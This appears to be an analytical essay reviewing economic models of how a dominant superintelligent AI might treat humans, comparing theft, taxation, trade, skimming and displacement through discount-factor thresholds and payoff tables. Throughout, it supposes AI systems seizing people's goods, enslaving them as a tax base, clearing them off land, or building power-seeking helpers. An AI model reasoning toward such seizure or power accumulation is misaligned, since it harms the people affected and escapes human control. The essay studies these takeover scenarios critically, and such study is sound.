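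Punishment also costs the people who impose it. Suppose a theft does $5 million of harm, and it would cost people $2 million to recover the zinc and fine the AI. They will do so, and an AI that foresees this will pay for its zinc. If the response would cost $8 million, they will not respond, and the AI will steal. Thompson compares this to the crime that every society tolerates because preventing all of it would cost too much.

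An AI that people can punish isn't yet a dominant party. In the next case, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the areas nearby, and people can move part of their zinc production to one of those areas. If the local AI steals everything, they leave for good, so it may do better to skim, taking little enough that they stay.

This protection requires a rival that takes less and an AI that loses something when people leave. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc, be kinder, or be better at stealing. An AI that wanted people's land would gain if they left, and would not have to remove them itself.

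### The patient monopolist

Thompson next assumes there are no rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. His argument comes from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson got the idea while reading about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed a place and moved on.

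Olson argues that a bandit who stays in one place will want to collect again next year. He therefore does better to take only part of what people produce, so they have a reason to keep producing, and to protect them from other bandits. Olson says such a ruler has an *encompassing interest*, a stake in the whole society's output large enough that he gains when the society prospers.

To turn this into a threshold, let S be what the AI gets in the period when it steals everything. People then have little reason to work, so it gets a smaller amount, s, in each later period. Let T be what it gets each period if it taxes people instead. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's patience. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values a unit of zinc next period as much as 0.9 of a unit now.

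Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing everything is worth S now and s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the threshold is 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI taxes if it is more patient than that and steals if it is less patient. The same inequality determines whether an AI with rivals skims, where T is the amount it skims and s is what it gets after people have fled.

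The AI does not trade in either case, because it never pays for what it can take. People survive as a tax base. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, and says a patient slave-owner would provide food, medical care and education as far as they raised output. This protects people only from cruelty that is unprofitable.

He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. But it could survive and still lose power. Olson points out that a ruler who expects to lose power soon will confiscate anything worth more than the taxes it would yield in the time he has left. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it could be in the same position. If it saw a 30 per cent chance each period of losing control, its δ could be at most 0.7, and with the payoffs above it would steal.

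Some researchers hope to build AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have the least reason to leave people anything. His warning seems right within his model, although it leaves out the chance that short-sightedness would stop the AI from becoming powerful.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a more basic doubt about Olson's theory, which treats the bandit much like a profit-maximising business. Stalin and Mao were also stationary bandits, and a ruler may want things that conflict with a healthy tax base. An AI that wants only paperclips is perhaps closer to Olson's calculating bandit than Stalin or Mao was.

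Olson also compares his bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, unlike a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because a rancher keeps cattle only while they are profitable. Olson says that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, since captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to justify guarding them. An encompassing interest therefore requires a surplus. In Thompson's argument, the surplus comes from comparative advantage, since his AI would rather spend its processing power on interstellar engineering than on making zinc.

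### Goods that don't exist yet

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs each have weak control over the same zinc. It has no future tax revenue to protect, so it will steal whatever it finds. But people move first and can choose to produce only enough zinc for themselves.

Here S is again what the AI gets by stealing a large stock, and s is what it gets by stealing the little that people keep for their own use. E is what it gets from trade, and I is what it gets by ignoring people and doing something else. Thompson ranks these S > E > I > s, so the AI steals if people produce a lot, but does better by ignoring them than by stealing if they produce only for themselves.

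The AI can do better still by paying in advance for zinc that people will produce later. Because it has to wait, the trade is worth only βE to it now, where β is the discount factor for that wait. It pays in advance if βE is at least I, or

β ≥ I/E

If I is 15 and E is 20, the threshold is 0.75. A less patient AI ignores people, who then live at subsistence. (These payoffs don't belong with the monopolist's. In that case Thompson puts s above E, and here he puts it below.)

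The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of traders travelled inland from the coast to obtain ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns and were often strong enough to plunder the villages they visited. Villagers kept their stocks low, because a caravan couldn't seize rubber that nobody had collected. They also asked for payment in advance, usually in goods they would soon use up, such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol. Once a caravan had paid, it had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

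Leeson relied on reports by about 20 European travellers. The travellers rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when traders mainly wanted slaves, but often mention it later, when the trade had shifted to ivory, rubber and wax. The timing fits his theory, since villagers could withhold these goods, but not people, by leaving them uncollected. It isn't conclusive, because collecting rubber or hunting elephants could take months, and people might have wanted an advance for that reason alone.

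The villagers also had to keep their side of the bargain. Leeson and Thompson both assume that a party that takes the advance and produces nothing loses part of what little it has, but neither counts the effort it saves. Suppose an advance is worth 20 to people, making the zinc takes effort worth 6, and the AI would seize goods worth 4 if they didn't make it. They would gain 16 by breaking the promise and 14 by keeping it, so an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay the advance. A harsher punishment would solve the problem, but an AI that could threaten people into repaying a debt could presumably threaten them into producing zinc without an advance. Withholding output works only against a party that can seize goods but can't force people to work.

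Withholding also fails for things that already exist. Leeson allows for villages that held much of their wealth as slaves and livestock. If plundering such a village is worth W, and W is more than the caravan would get by staying at home, the caravan trades only if its discount factor is above W/E. With E at 20, a W of 18 raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9, and if W is 20 or more, no caravan is patient enough to trade. These villages demanded tribute from visiting traders, so patient caravans in effect paid for the damage done by impatient ones. Land is like livestock in this respect, because people who refuse to dig zinc still can't withhold the ground it lies in.

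### An AI that stays at home

Thompson gets trade in the one-shot case because he sets E, the dominant party's payoff from trading with people, above I, its payoff from ignoring them. If I is greater than E, the threshold I/E is above 1. Since β, the party's patience, can't exceed 1, the party won't trade however patient it is.

A small change would reverse the ranking. Suppose the zinc is worth 20 to the AI before subtracting the cost of dealing with people. If explaining the order, making the payment and collecting the goods take 6, E falls to 14. Ignoring people still gives the AI 15, so it ignores them. This is the engagement condition again, with the value of the AI's next-best use of its time added to the dealing cost.

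Thompson explains in a footnote that stealing a very small stock is worse for the AI than ignoring people, because it could use the energy, computing power and attention elsewhere. The same applies to the attention it would use for trading. Credit takes more attention than most trade, since the AI has to come back later to collect. In all four of his cases, the AI also knows from the start that people exist and have zinc, so it doesn't have to use any resources to find that out.

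Thompson also treats ignoring as safe. In the one-shot case, people whom the AI ignores live poorly if they produce only for themselves, but the AI leaves them alone. Leeson had good reason to treat the same choice as harmless, because his caravans' third option was to stay at home, hundreds of miles from the village. Thompson replaces staying at home with ignoring, which doesn't keep the AI at a distance. An AI on Earth could ignore people and still build over their fields, just as builders who ignore an anthill destroy it.

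Thompson regards pollution as a kind of theft because it lowers the value of what people own without compensating them. Where people can punish the AI, the threat of punishment discourages it from polluting. A patient monopolist will also limit its pollution to protect its own tax base. Both answers are sensible, but they apply only to people who can punish the AI or produce something it wants.

In his conclusion he considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect. He suggests that they could bribe it to stop if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce, and that greater harm would give them more incentive to find a way. But people facing extinction would offer everything they had, and that may still not be enough if the AI needs none of it. They would have to offer something worth more to the AI than what it would lose by changing its plans, such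 as an end to sabotage.

The largest omission is displacement. Thompson's AI can take people's zinc, but it can't replace them with machines or use their land for something else. Suppose his monopolist could also clear people away. It would seize the 100 they had already produced, spend 170 on clearing the site, and get 40 from it in each later period. Displacement would be worth –70 + 40δ/(1 − δ) in total. The table compares this with taxing and stealing, using the earlier payoffs.

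| δ | Tax forever | Steal everything | Clear the ground | The AI's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 110 | –30 | Steal |
| 0.8 | 150 | 140 | 90 | Tax |
| 0.9 | 300 | 190 | 290 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 600 | 290 | 690 | Clear the ground |

The AI now taxes only if its δ is between 0.78 and about 0.91. Below that range, it is too impatient to spare people. Above it, the AI removes them, because the one-time expense of clearing the site matters less to an agent that expects to use it for a very long time. If the site yielded only 25 a period, less than the tax, clearing would never be the best choice. So Thompson's claim that patience protects people holds only while they bring in more than the cleared site would. Where the displacement value is high, a patient AI is more dangerous than an impatient one with the same options.

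### The jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) presents a simpler model without trade. The model ranks agents by strength, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. Everyone knows the ranking, so nobody fights, and taking uses up no resources. A division of goods is an equilibrium if no one is both able and willing to take more.

Letting the agents choose in order of strength, strongest first, gives the allocation. For example, suppose there are ten loaves and three people. The strongest can eat six loaves, the second strongest three, and the weakest five. The first two take all they can eat, which leaves one loaf for the weakest.

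The result is efficient in economists' usual sense, because nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and it would still be efficient if the weakest person starved. In his closing comments, Rubinstein called the article a rhetorical exercise, meant to make students notice what they are really learning when they read textbook praise of markets for the same property.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the weakest person gets something only because the others can consume a limited amount. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without this limit, the strongest agent would take everything. They defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much, though they agree that the desire for wealth may be unlimited. This defence doesn't apply to an AI that always wants more paperclips.

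When the two authors add production to the model, a case close to the anthill appears. Piccione pointed out that there may be several ways to produce everything the strongest agent wants, and that the agent may pick one that leaves the next agent worse off than necessary. If a mill could run equally well on wind or on the village's only stream, a stronger party that didn't care about the village might use the stream, even though it would lose nothing by using wind. Caring even slightly about the weaker party would be enough to prevent the harm. A bargain would also prevent it, if the stronger party thought negotiating was worthwhile.

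*Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) combines coercion with trade. Coercion works only up to a point, beyond which the two sides can improve on the result by exchanging goods voluntarily. The stronger side threatens to take what it can, and the two bargain from there. Both can gain from the exchange, but the weaker side can still end up worse off than it was before the threat. In the hotdog example, Sylvania would gain from trade only compared with what Freedonia had threatened to leave it.

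### An AI that fears its own helpers

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) adds a paperclip-making AI to the jungle. If the AI is stronger than every human and can still turn the last unit of resources into more paperclips, it takes everything. Gans then lets the AI start with no power and spend resources to gain it. The AI still ends up with everything if each increase in power brings in more resources than the AI spent on it.

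Gans nevertheless gives a reason why the AI might hold back. Suppose it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power at full speed requires an AI whose goal is to gain power. That helper would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources to gain still more power, leaving it unable to make any paperclips. The paperclip AI would lose control of the helper, just as people worry about losing control of an AI they have built, so it never switches the helper on.

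The AI will still build research helpers, because they have no means of taking anything from it. But it stays too weak to seize resources, so it has to get what it needs through voluntary trade. Gans concludes that the AI can't make people worse off.

Gans's argument depends heavily on the AI needing a separate helper. He says he can't settle whether an AI could instead rewrite itself while keeping its original goal. If it could, the restraint would disappear. Thompson sets the argument aside for a similar reason, since he is interested in an AI strong enough to control anything it creates.

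The AI's restraint also depends on the helper being almost certain to betray it. Suppose the AI values each paperclip equally and can make a million by trading or a billion with all the world's resources. It should then switch on the helper if the chance of keeping control is above one in a thousand. Gans argues that even a helper designed to hand everything over might keep accumulating power in case it was still needed, which makes betrayal likely, but an AI would have to be very confident in that argument to turn down the gamble.

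His conclusion that people can't be worse off is also too strong, because an AI that never stole anything could still outbid them for land or pollute it. Since his AI remains weak, his model is relevant to whether a dominant party would arise, but not to how it would treat anyone.

### Customers who never buy back

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different kind of pessimistic result, in a model where nobody steals or fights. Each agent decides what share of its money to spend on its own products and what share on others', and Cai and colleagues calculate how much money and satisfaction each agent has in the long run.

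For trade between two agents to last, each must get at least twice as much from the other's products as from its own. Suppose each starts with 50 cents, and a dollar buys an agent 1 unit of satisfaction from its own products or 1.5 from the other's. Each gets 0.75 a round if both buy only from each other, and 0.5 if both buy only their own products. But if one stops buying from the other while the other continues, the one that stopped eventually holds all the money and gets 1 a round. Each is therefore tempted to stop, and trade collapses even though it made both better off. If the other's products were worth 2 per dollar, each would get 1 a round from trading, and neither would gain by stopping.

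They then consider two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. Any buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human, so the AIs buy only from themselves and each other. If the humans kept buying from the AIs, that money would never come back, and the humans would eventually run out. In every equilibrium, the humans deal only with themselves and each other, and gain nothing from the AIs.

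The proof is valid, but it assumes that the satisfaction a dollar buys from each seller is fixed. A human with no customers therefore can't attract any by lowering the price, which rules out comparative advantage. Slow Sylvania found a buyer for its hotdogs by accepting a low enough price. If prices could fall, the humans might do the same, though perhaps not at a price they could live on.

In this setting, being "useless" is also less bad for the humans than it sounds, because the AIs take nothing from them and the humans go on trading with each other as if the AIs weren't there.

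None of these models requires the stronger party to spend resources to find out whether the weaker one is worth dealing with. They differ more in how they treat the resources that dealing requires and the use of the weaker party's land.

| Model | Noticing | Dealing costs | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | The AI already knows that people have zinc | Left out of the four cases; mentioned for a bribe | Not an option; pollution counts as theft |
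| Leeson | Caravans know of the villages | Caravans pay to travel | Not an option; a caravan can stay at home |
| Piccione and Rubinstein | Everyone knows who is stronger | No trade, and taking is free | Not an option; wasteful production can harm the weak |
| Gans | The AI knows what it could take | Trade is free, but gaining power is not | The AI can take every resource, including those people live on |
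| Cai and colleagues | Everyone knows what each seller offers | None | Not an option |

Including the effort that these models omit wouldn't always hurt the weak. If seizing goods took effort in the jungle model, stronger agents would leave behind whatever wasn't worth collecting, and the weakest might end up with more. But a stronger party that finds people too troublesome to rob may also find them too troublesome to trade with. They are then safe only if it has no use for the place where they live.
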